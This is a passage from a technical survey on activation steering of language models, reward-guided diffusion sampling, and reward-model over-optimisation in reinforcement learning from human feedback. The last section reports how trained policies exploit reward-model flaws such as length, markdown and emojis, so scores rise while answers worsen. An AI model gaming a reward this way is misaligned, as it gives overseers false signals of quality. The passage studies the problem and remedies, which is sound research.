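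In all 14 cases, seven each in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The intervening layers had therefore not quickly turned the vector into a task representation that could persist without it.

Alternatively, those layers may already have cancelled part of $v$. If they had cancelled half, $c$ would contain $-v/2$, and subtracting all of $v$ would push the state in the opposite direction, which could hide a useful change elsewhere in $c$. Even so, engineers shouldn't assume that a vector stops having an effect after a few layers, especially if they plan to modify the same direction again in a later layer.

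### From one token to the next

While a model writes, it caches what each layer's attention computed from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. If engineers steer a token at layer 20, its cache entries at all later layers come from the changed state, and every later token can attend to them. In a long answer, the effects of hundreds of small edits could in principle add up.

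*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) looked for such a build-up while steering reasoning models to express less self-doubt. VERS uses one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt about its own work, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector is the average change this made to the rebuilt states. VERS adds the vector at paragraph breaks, scaled to the length of the hidden state there. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

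To check for fading, Vitenko used a close variant of the vector on 120 questions and counted the paragraphs that started with words such as "Wait" or "But".

| Paragraphs | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade. This doesn't show how long a single edit lasts, because VERS repeats the edit at every break. The count also can't fall below zero, so it wouldn't show the effect getting stronger. There was no sign of growing damage, since repetition within the steered answers fell towards the end and paragraph length stayed about the same.

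A second test measured the cache directly. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. The text was identical both times, so any difference had to come from the hidden states. For tokens right after a steered break, the vector changed the probability by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2.

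The cached edits therefore had very little effect on most later tokens, far from the worst case in which errors grow with the square of the length. The remaining 0.9% is still about 22 tokens in an average answer, and one different word can change the rest of a solution. VERS also mainly affects later text through the words the model has already written, which this test leaves out. Once the model has written "Therefore" instead of "Wait", the following tokens depend on that word even if the cache contains no trace of the vector.

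VERS changes only about 3% to 5% of tokens, so these results may not apply to steering at every token. Vitenko cites other work where editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. The choice of tokens probably matters too. Herbster and colleagues' edits to the system prompt had a large effect on the answer, but paragraph breaks may hold less information that later tokens depend on.

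Steering can also undermine a probe that is meant to control it. Vitenko fitted a probe on unsteered answers to predict whether the next paragraph would begin a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. During steered generation, a positive prediction switched the steering off for that paragraph break and the next three. This preserved no more accuracy than skipping the same share of breaks at random and saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%).

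One possible reason is that steering changes the states the probe is used on. Vitenko notes that such a gate has to work while steering alters what comes later. Another possible reason is that only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt corrected an error, so even a good probe would mostly switch the steering off for no benefit.

### Increasing the strength

A stronger push usually changes behaviour more at first, and then the text deteriorates. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose that this happens because the state leaves the region the model normally occupies, so the later layers can no longer process it reliably. They describe the loss with a validity factor $D(m)$, where $m$ is the steering strength:

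$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Validity is highest at $m_0$, where the steered state is closest to the normal region. $L$ sets how far the state can move before validity drops, and $p$ sets how fast it drops. The log-odds that the model prefers the intended behaviour are then

$$(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the vector lines up with the behaviour, and $\beta$ and $b$ are constants. The ability to write a sensible answer follows the same kind of curve without the $\alpha m$ term, so it only declines.

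With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 25$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and the other constants set to zero, a strength of 1 gives log-odds of 0.96. A strength of 5 gives 2.5, half the value a linear relationship would give. The log-odds then fall to 2.0 at a strength of 10 and 1.2 at 20. A builder who kept increasing the strength to get more of the behaviour would eventually get less of it, and worse text.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B under steering and two kinds of weight changes. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but this is weak evidence for the proposed cause. The formula for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers, because positive and negative strengths get their own $m_0$, $L$ and $p$, and another flexible curve with a similar shape might fit as well. Xu and colleagues also did not measure how far the states were from the normal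 region.

Shih and colleagues compared the length of their steering vectors with the natural change in the hidden state between a prompt with shuffled examples and the same prompt with correct ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen they produced 54% of the effect of replacing the state at every remaining layer with the one from the correct prompt, and in Llama they produced 82%. When scaled down to the length of the natural change, they produced 0.7% in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama.

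Both models were steered in settings chosen because steering worked there, so the ratios may not be typical. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length, including a vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one, so adding a large vector can evidently produce the right answer even if the vector doesn't represent the right task.

Distance alone doesn't explain the damage, though. In the VERS experiments, adding random vectors as long as the hidden state turned the state by about 45 degrees but barely changed accuracy on the mathematics tests, perhaps partly because the vectors affected so few tokens. The VERS vector did cause trouble when it was too strong. When it was twice as long as the hidden state, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached its token limit in 39% of attempts at competition problems.

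One way to avoid excessive strength is to train the vector while it is being added. Xu and colleagues do this with a loss that rewards the intended preference and penalises reductions in the probability of ordinary answers. On a personality test with Gemma-2-9B, their trained vector reached 99% accuracy, compared with 53% for a mean-difference vector and 50% without steering. Two other training methods reached 97% and 98%, so most of the gain came from training the vector rather than this particular loss.

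### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line can move a hidden state outside the region where states normally lie, even if the line ends inside that region. Suppose the hidden states for the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's state lies. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

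In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found such a loop in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's state with points along either the curve or the straight line. Probability moved from one day to the next in order along the curve, but along the line it jumped between non-adjacent days and, near the middle, sometimes went to unrelated words.

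The researchers also measured how much the output probabilities differed from the model's natural ones. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, and on average the total was 2.8 times as large along the line. The researchers then searched for states that would produce natural outputs, and these lay closer to the curve than to the line.

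Both paths have the same endpoints, so the curve's advantage is limited to the points between them. An engineer who wants the state for Thursday could substitute it directly. Fitting the curve also requires a concept with known values, such as days or ages. Honesty and refusal may not have such values, and engineers usually steer them by adding a vector to many different states, not by moving between two averages. A curve is most useful for setting a graded property to an intermediate value.

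### Editing states with a value function

The mismatch is most severe when a signal fitted on unedited states decides how to edit them. In a 2024 method called RE-Control, Kong and colleagues trained a small neural network, the value function $V$, to predict from a hidden state how well a reward model would score the finished answer. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, describe how the method uses this prediction during generation. At each token it starts with no edit and repeatedly moves the edit $u$ in the direction that raises the predicted value fastest:

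$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla V(s + u),$$

where $s$ is the unedited state and $\alpha$ is the step size. A fixed vector may land in a region where $V$ is wrong by accident. Here the search looks for high predictions, so it is drawn to states where $V$ is too optimistic.

Suppose the true value of moving a distance $x$ is $x - x^2/4$, but $V$ was fitted only on small values of $x$ and predicts $x$. Its gradient is 1 everywhere, so $V$ gives the search no stopping point, and with a step size of 0.5 each step adds 0.5 to $x$. After 4 steps the true value reaches its maximum of 1. After 8 steps it is back to 0, and after 12 it is −3, while $V$ predicts 6.

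RE-Control limits its edits through the step size and the number of steps. Neither caps the length of an edit, because a steeper value function moves the state further in the same number of steps. Ashrafi and colleagues tested both settings in their own version of the method and found the highest reward with a step size of about 0.5 and 100 steps per token. Larger values of either lowered the reward, although it changed little near the peak. They warn that the best settings may vary between domains, so a limit tuned on one kind of prompt may be wrong for another.

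Their version also changes how the value function is fitted. One added term trains it to score preferred answers above rejected ones. Another keeps its score for the model's own answer close to its score for the preferred answer, to discourage over-optimisation. With both terms, its answers beat human-preferred ones slightly more often than RE-Control's did. The gains were 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and about 2 points with other judges on two datasets that the value function had not been fitted on.

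These terms may make the value function less extreme, but Ashrafi and colleagues still fit it only on states from the unedited model. A more direct remedy would be to refit it on edited states, much as Oertell and colleagues did for image generation. The reward model would supply the new scores.

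## Applying signals from clean data to noisy or masked states

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Nearly every state along the way is noisy, but most image classifiers and reward models were fitted on finished images. Text diffusion models have a similar problem, with masked words in place of noise.

### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

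$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the image is intact ($\alpha_t = 1$, $\sigma_t = 0$), and at $t = 1$ only noise is left ($\alpha_t = 0$, $\sigma_t = 1$). The model receives $x_t$ and learns to predict the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) describes how generation reverses this process. Generation starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats from the slightly less noisy state.

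Guidance adds a push at each step towards images with a higher reward $r$. The right quantity to increase is the expected reward of the finished image,

$$V_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t],$$

where the average covers all the clean images that the noisy state could still become. Early in generation there are a great many of these, and this is also when the model settles the coarse layout of the picture. A reward model fitted on finished images can't compute $V_t$ directly, because $x_t$ looks like nothing in its fitting data.

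### Fitting the signal on noised data

The most direct remedy is to add noise to the labelled images and fit the signal at every noise level. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRM* with 1.4 million examples, mostly pairs of images labelled with the one people preferred. At each training step, they added noise at a random level to both images, gave the reward model that level as an input, and applied the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They built the reward model from an image diffusion model, which had already learned to process noisy images.

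The reward model trained to score noisy images picked the preferred finished image in 64% to 82% of pairs across four benchmarks. A reward model of similar size that scores only finished images did so in 58% to 81%. Learning to score noisy images therefore didn't reduce accuracy on clean ones by much, although the two models also differ in what they were built from.

Noise destroys some of the information needed to compute a score. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) deals with this by having the reward model predict how uncertain each score is. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward model's performance depends on the noise level at which it scores an image, and combines several levels to get a steadier result.

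A reward model's scores on noisy states also depend on which images the developers added noise to when fitting it. If the images came from a dataset, the model learns to predict the average reward of the dataset images that could have produced a given noisy state. But the generator will turn that state into one of its own images for a particular prompt, and those images may have a different average reward. Suppose 10% of the dataset images earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, but for the current prompt the generator produces images that earn 1 60% of the time. Close to pure noise, the state reveals almost nothing about the final image, so the model's score is about 0.1 when it should be 0.6. When little noise is left, the state already shows which kind of image it will become, and the two values agree.

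*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) proves that this mismatch between the dataset's possible images and the generator's never shrinks, on average, as noise increases. One way to reduce the mismatch is to collect noisy states from the generator's denoising runs, as *LatSearch* (2026) does for video.

### Scoring an estimate of the clean image

Fitting a new model for every reward takes work. To use an existing reward model instead, developers can estimate the clean image from the noisy one and score the estimate. Averaging both sides of the noising formula over everything that could have produced $x_t$, and rearranging, gives

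$$\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]}{\alpha_t}.$$

This is a form of Tweedie's formula. A diffusion model trained to predict noise by minimizing squared error already approximates $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$, so the estimate takes only one pass through the model.

Scoring the average of the possible clean samples can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the reward is $x^2$. The estimate is 0, which has a reward of 0, but every finished sample has a reward of 1. The average of many sharp images is also blurred, and a reward model fitted on sharp images may score it badly for that reason.

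The difference $\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] - r(\mathbb{E}[x_0])$ is called the Jensen gap, and it is zero when the reward is linear. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives that the gap is at most $L/2$ times the variance of $x_0$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the reward can change. In the example, $L$ is 2 and the variance is 1, so the limit is 1, which equals the actual gap.

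The gap also closes as the noise disappears. If $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, the estimate in the example is $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t / \sigma_t^2)$. The table uses a clean value of +1 and a noise sample of zero.

| Noise level $t$ | Estimate of the clean value | Score of the estimate | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

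A wrong score can also push generation the wrong way. If the reward were $1 - x^2$, every finished sample, at +1 or −1, would score 0, but an estimate of 0 would score 1. Guidance would then hold the state near 0, where no finished sample lies.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) found that, for a diffusion model trained on simple two-dimensional data, these estimates were accurate at low noise but little better than random at high noise. Kim tested single guided steps on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the guidance came from scoring the estimate, a step at high noise raised a learned measure of human preference less than half as much as a step at low noise. The same was true when the guidance came from a value model fitted on noised dataset images.

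Kim's remedy combines the two approaches. It takes one ordinary denoising step to a less noisy state, applies the value model there, and computes how changing the current state would change that score. The method reduces to the plain value model if the step has zero length, and to the one-step estimate if the step goes all the way to zero noise. Two preference scores were highest when the state ahead had 60% to 80% of the current noise. Looking only one small sampling step ahead may help less, since the next state is nearly as noisy. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) makes this criticism of several methods for fine-tuning diffusion models, and notes that some of them train a small network to predict the Jensen gap.

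Scoring the estimate can still be useful. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an unmodified model that rates how attractive an image is. The method runs four candidates at once, adjusts each using the gradient of the score and continues with the more promising ones. It raised the average rating to 1.61 times that of the unguided model, while three methods that use only gradients reached 1.15 to 1.27 times. It also took about 41 times as long as ordinary generation. The same model supplied both the guidance and the rating, so the higher ratings don't show that people would like the images that much more.

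### Adding known noise to a known image

During training, developers can avoid most of the estimation error by building the noisy state themselves. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) add known noise to a clean image, then reconstruct the image and score it. They report that this gives a stable reward at every noise level, so they can sample the level uniformly when training an image generator.

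Their reconstruction formula still subtracts the noise that the model predicts, and on its own that is just the one-step estimate again. The recorded noise helps if it replaces most of the prediction. Suppose the model's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ removes only a small amount $\delta$ of the noise and the recorded $\epsilon$ removes the rest:

$$\frac{x_t - \delta\hat\epsilon - (\sigma_t - \delta)\epsilon}{\alpha_t} = x_0 + \frac{\delta\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)}{\alpha_t}.$$

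With $\delta = \sigma_t/10$, the error is one tenth that of the one-step estimate. The score still depends on $\hat\epsilon$, so it can be used to train the model.

This remedy works only in training. When the model generates a new picture, there is no clean image or recorded noise, and each state comes from the model's own earlier steps.

Galashov and colleagues also train on noised real images, to learn how strongly to guide at each noise level and for each prompt. They add noise to a real image, remove part of it with guidance, and compare the result with the same image noised directly to the lower level. The learned strengths brought generated images statistically closer to real ones than a constant strength did. But each training step starts from a noised real image, whereas during generation each guided step starts from the output of the previous one.

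### Guidance leads to states outside the noised data

That difference can make a classifier fail even if it was fitted at every noise level. Oertell and colleagues describe the usual procedure: generate images without guidance, score them, add noise and fit the classifier. But guidance aims for a different distribution, which multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of guidance. Suppose 1% of unguided images earn a reward of 0 and the other 99% earn −5. With $\eta = 1$, the rare images make up

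$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-5}} \approx 60\%$$

of the target. The classifier has to be accurate mainly on the kind of image that supplied 1% of its fitting data.

To fix this, they refit the classifier over several rounds on guided states, which they label by letting the unguided model finish each image. These labels are correct even for states the unguided model would rarely reach, because the probability of each final image depends only on the current state, not on how generation got there. The problem is therefore covariate shift in the strict sense, and training on new states with correct labels is enough to fix it.

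The procedure also avoids the Jensen gap, because the classifier learns the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over finished images instead of scoring an average image. It predicts a histogram of possible rewards rather than a single number, so users can change $\eta$ later without refitting. A much larger $\eta$ could still lead to states missing from the data.

Oertell and colleagues prove that, for the classifier from at least one of $N$ rounds, the expected distance between the generated distribution and the target is at most

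$$\varepsilon_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,g_{\max}^2\,L^2\,\gamma_N.$$

The distance is KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. $\varepsilon_T$ is the error from starting generation at pure noise, $T$ is the length of the process, and $g_{\max}$ is the largest rate at which it adds noise. $\gamma_N$ measures how much worse the classifiers predicted over all rounds than the single best classifier chosen afterwards. It typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term.

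$L$ is the most demanding part of the guarantee. It requires a classifier with accurate values to also have accurate slopes, since guidance follows the slope. This can fail, for example, with an error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, which never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope that reaches 10. Smoothness conditions can replace this assumption, but they introduce factors as large as $e^{4\eta R}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. This factor is about 3,000 when $\eta R$ is 2. The proof gives good reason to expect improvement over the rounds, but little indication of how many rounds strong guidance needs.

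The experiments covered two image tasks and two biological sequence tasks. The table gives the median reward, where higher is better. The two middle columns are versions of an earlier method, SVDD, which tries several candidates at each step and continues with the best.

| Task | Unguided | Candidates ranked by a value model fitted on unguided samples | Candidates ranked by the true reward | Classifier refitted on guided states |
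|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image files (negative file size) | −101.4 | −54.3 | −51.1 | −13.6 |
| Attractive images | 5.62 | 5.70 | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| DNA enhancers | 0.12 | 5.07 | 5.35 | 7.40 |
| RNA sequences | 0.41 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The refitted classifier did best on all four tasks. But it guides generation with a gradient, while the SVDD methods choose among candidates, so refitting may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, the reward rose with more rounds of refitting. This is more direct evidence that refitting helps, although each round also added data.

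The method required little computation for these tasks. The file size task took four rounds of 1,400 images each, and the attractiveness task took eight rounds, with 10,500 images in the first and 1,400 in each of the others. Generating an image took 6.06 seconds with guidance and 5.99 without.

### Masked words in place of noise

Many text diffusion models start from a row of mask symbols. At each step the model predicts all the missing words, keeps some of its predictions and masks the rest again. The share of masked words serves as the noise level. Unlike the language models discussed so far, these models attend in both directions, so a word's hidden state can change after the word is fixed.

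Anyone steering such a model has to decide whether to fit on masked positions, visible words or both. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the first two options in *DLM-Scope* using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, and adding one to the hidden state works like adding a steering vector.

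The researchers fitted one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on visible words. They then steered short texts over 30 denoising steps. Their steering score adds the gain in the intended concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. The table shows the scores for Dream-7B, which they steered at every position.

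| Features fitted on | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked positions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Visible words | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Neither set of features is consistently better. The second model, LLaDA-8B, is a clearer test of transfer because the researchers steered only its masked positions. At layer 26, features fitted on visible words scored 0.20 there, and features fitted on masked positions scored 0.17. At layer 1, both scored 0.13. Features fitted on visible words therefore carried over to masked positions at these layers, and the small differences in score may be noise.

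Transfer between versions of a model depended more on the layer. Autoencoders fitted on the base version of Dream worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as ones fitted there, except at layer 27. Steering the base model had scored highest at that layer, so features may transfer poorly to another version even from the layer where steering works best.

The order in which the model fills in words also affects its hidden states. On 800 school mathematics questions, Dream answered 8% correctly when it filled positions in random order and 56% to 59% when it started with the words it was most confident about. In the more accurate orders, the deep-layer features at a position kept changing after its word was fixed. The states during generation may therefore differ from those of the finished text a probe was fitted on, even at positions whose words are final.

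### When to steer

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders on hidden states from four text diffusion models at all masking rates, then tracked when features for topic, sentiment and style became active during generation.

The timing varied a great deal. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half of their final change after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the change in sentiment came in the first eighth of generation, but only 27% to 35% of the change in topic and style. In Dream, every attribute formed in the last quarter. (These figures are for the deepest layer studied, and the timing in some models differs between layers.)

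Steering with the same strength throughout therefore wastes much of the push on steps where the attribute has already formed or hasn't begun to. Suppose a push of size $m_t$ at step $t$ changes the attribute by $m_t s_t$ and does damage proportional to $m_t^2$. For a fixed amount of total damage, the largest change comes from making $m_t$ proportional to $s_t$. Compared with a constant push over $T$ steps, the gain is

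$$\frac{\sqrt{T \sum_t s_t^2}}{\sum_t s_t}.$$

In MDLM, 71% of the change in topic occurs in the first of eight equal blocks of steps. If the other 29% were spread evenly over the remaining seven blocks, and $s_t$ followed the same pattern, timing would give about twice the effect for the same damage.

Zhou and colleagues set the steering strength in each block in proportion to the share of the change that happens there. They measured control as a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute. Without steering, this confidence was 31% to 35%. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table shows results averaged over the three attributes, each steered alone at the best strength that kept the text acceptable.

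| Model | Control, constant | Control, timed | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, constant | Fluency, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The benefit of timed steering is clearest in MDLM, where perplexity was 60, compared with 86 under constant steering, and control was nearly the same. Perplexity without steering was 46. In SEDD and LLaDA, timed steering also produced better text but reduced control by about 9 to 10 points, so part of the improvement may come from steering less.

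When control was equal, timed steering produced better text in 82% of comparisons. The researchers also report equal or better text in 97.5% of comparisons at the same strength setting, but this is less informative because timed steering reaches full strength only in its peak block and pushes less everywhere else. When text quality was equal, timed steering had higher control in only 47% of comparisons, perhaps because control had often already levelled off. The main benefit therefore seems to be less damage to the text rather than stronger control.

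Timing also made the steering strength easier to choose. Using one strength for all seven combinations of attributes lowered control from its best value by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points with timed steering and 1.4 to 9.2 points with constant steering.

Dream was the main exception. In steering for several attributes at once, timing lowered its fluency from 1.69 to 1.34 with almost no change in control. Even for single attributes, an ordinary mean-difference vector gave more fluent text than the timed features (2.96 against 2.21), with slightly less control (95.5% against 98.8%). Mean-difference vectors did badly in MDLM and LLaDA.

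A builder has to measure the timing separately for each model. A topic schedule copied from MDLM to Dream would apply most of the steering in the first eighth of generation, long before Dream's topic features begin to form.

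## Training or guiding a model with a reward model fitted on earlier outputs

Using a reward model for text, like using a classifier to guide image generation, produces outputs unlike those it was fitted on. Researchers usually fit the reward model on people's comparisons of answers from an initial model. As reinforcement learning changes that model (the policy), the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones people compared.

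The score can then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring it directly would require people to judge answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made it easier to study by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose preferences are treated as correct. A smaller reward model is trained to predict those preferences, and researchers can compare its score with the gold model's at any point in training.

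Suppose an answer's true quality rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 200 words, then falls at the same rate, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. If 95% of the initial model's answers are under 200 words, most labelled pairs favour the longer answer, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training might then push the policy to 400 words, where the true quality is back to 0 but a line with the original slope gives 4. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit.

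### Weighting the old comparisons

More comparisons from the initial model would not correct the line in this example, because most of them would again favour the longer answer. Ackermann and colleagues make the general point that, even with unlimited data, ordinary fitting finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the initial model's answers, while training the policy requires those with the lowest loss on the policy's own answers. The fitted parameters are therefore inconsistent for the policy, meaning that more data doesn't bring them to the right values. The updates computed from them are generally wrong too.

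The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, and covariate shift does lasting harm only in that case. Even a more flexible reward model has a problem in practice, because datasets are finite and contain little information about answers the initial model rarely wrote.

As a correction, Ackermann and colleagues weight each old comparison by how much more likely the policy is to write that pair of answers than the initial model was. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, they minimise the average of

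$$-w \log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ are the same for both models, so they cancel. Both models can compute the probability of any answer, so the method needs no new answers or labels, but it requires access to the model that wrote the labelled answers.

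The price is a smaller effective sample. Suppose four comparisons have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6. The effective number of comparisons is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{4^2}{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 12.96} \approx 1.2,$$

so the fit depends almost entirely on one of the four. Text makes this worse because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. If the policy gives each token of two 50-token answers a probability 5% higher than the initial model did, the pair's weight is already $1.05^{100} \approx 131$. The researchers' bound on the estimation error also grows in proportion to the largest possible weight $W$. Part of the bound is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so ten times the weight requires a hundred times the data to keep that part the same.

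For language models, they therefore flatten the weights heavily. They first replace the old model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps each weight at 10. Then they raise the result to the power 0.001. That power alone turns the four weights above into 0.998, 0.998, 0.998 and 1.001. This brings the effective sample size back to almost exactly 4 but leaves hardly any correction.

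### Results with periodic refitting

In theory the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues refit it after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also restart the value function, which estimates the expected reward during training, and penalise the policy for departing from its most recent version rather than from the initial model.

They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label the training data and evaluate the results. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers.

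| Model and task | Initial model | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
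| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard training in every row of the results table, by a lot on summaries and only a little on chat. It also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the outputs: its win rate was 70.4% after two refits, against 57.0% for standard training. It took somewhat longer, at 653 minutes in total instead of 549 for Pythia 1B.

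However, most of the gain may come from changing the reference point of the penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the reference point, with the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with one refit reached 68.6%. The weighted refit therefore added about 1 point, and the comparison used a single random seed. With two refits, the full method reached 71.7%, so the second refit may have contributed more.

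This also means the original reward model still gave useful guidance when the policy moved further from the initial model. In this experiment, the penalty seems to have limited the policy's improvement before the reward model's errors did. Even so, weakening the penalty throughout standard training didn't work as well as the full method.

The strength of the weighting had no clear effect either. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, without the mixture, gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. The ablations don't include the natural control, a reward model refitted with equal weights. Fitting a second reward model might help even without the weighting if its errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit.

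The clearest demonstration of the weights themselves is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, where the researchers used the raw weights. Standard training improved the true reward at first and then reduced it, while three rounds of refitting brought the policy close to the optimum. The principle therefore works, but it can hardly be applied at full strength to answers of 50 or 100 tokens.

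### Other ways to keep the reward model accurate

The alternatives differ mainly in what a developer must have.

| Approach | What it needs | Information about people's preferences on the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from the initial model | The initial model's probabilities | None, but the answers stay closer to the labelled ones |
| Importance weights | Old labels and both models' probabilities | Only from old comparisons that resemble the new answers |
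| Fresh labels | People or a trusted judge to compare new answers | Direct |
| Domain-invariant features (DIAL) | Old labels and unlabelled new answers | None |
| Reading the policy's hidden states (R2M) | Access to the policy's activations during training | None, because the reward model supplies its own labels |

The penalty is the standard remedy, but it can allow much larger changes than its name suggests. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial model, the best possible policy is

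$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Ackermann and colleagues used for most Pythia models, a 1-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, at the optimum. Training stops long before that point, so both the penalty and the number of updates limit the shift. The same $\beta$ limits the shift more when the reward model's scores have a smaller spread.

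One way to refit a reward model without collecting fresh labels is to generate several answers from the policy, group them by meaning, and train on comparisons that treat an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. Ackermann and colleagues' own version of this method gave Pythia 1B summaries a win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard training. It did better than standard training in only one of the four settings they tried. This is not surprising, because common answers aren't necessarily good.

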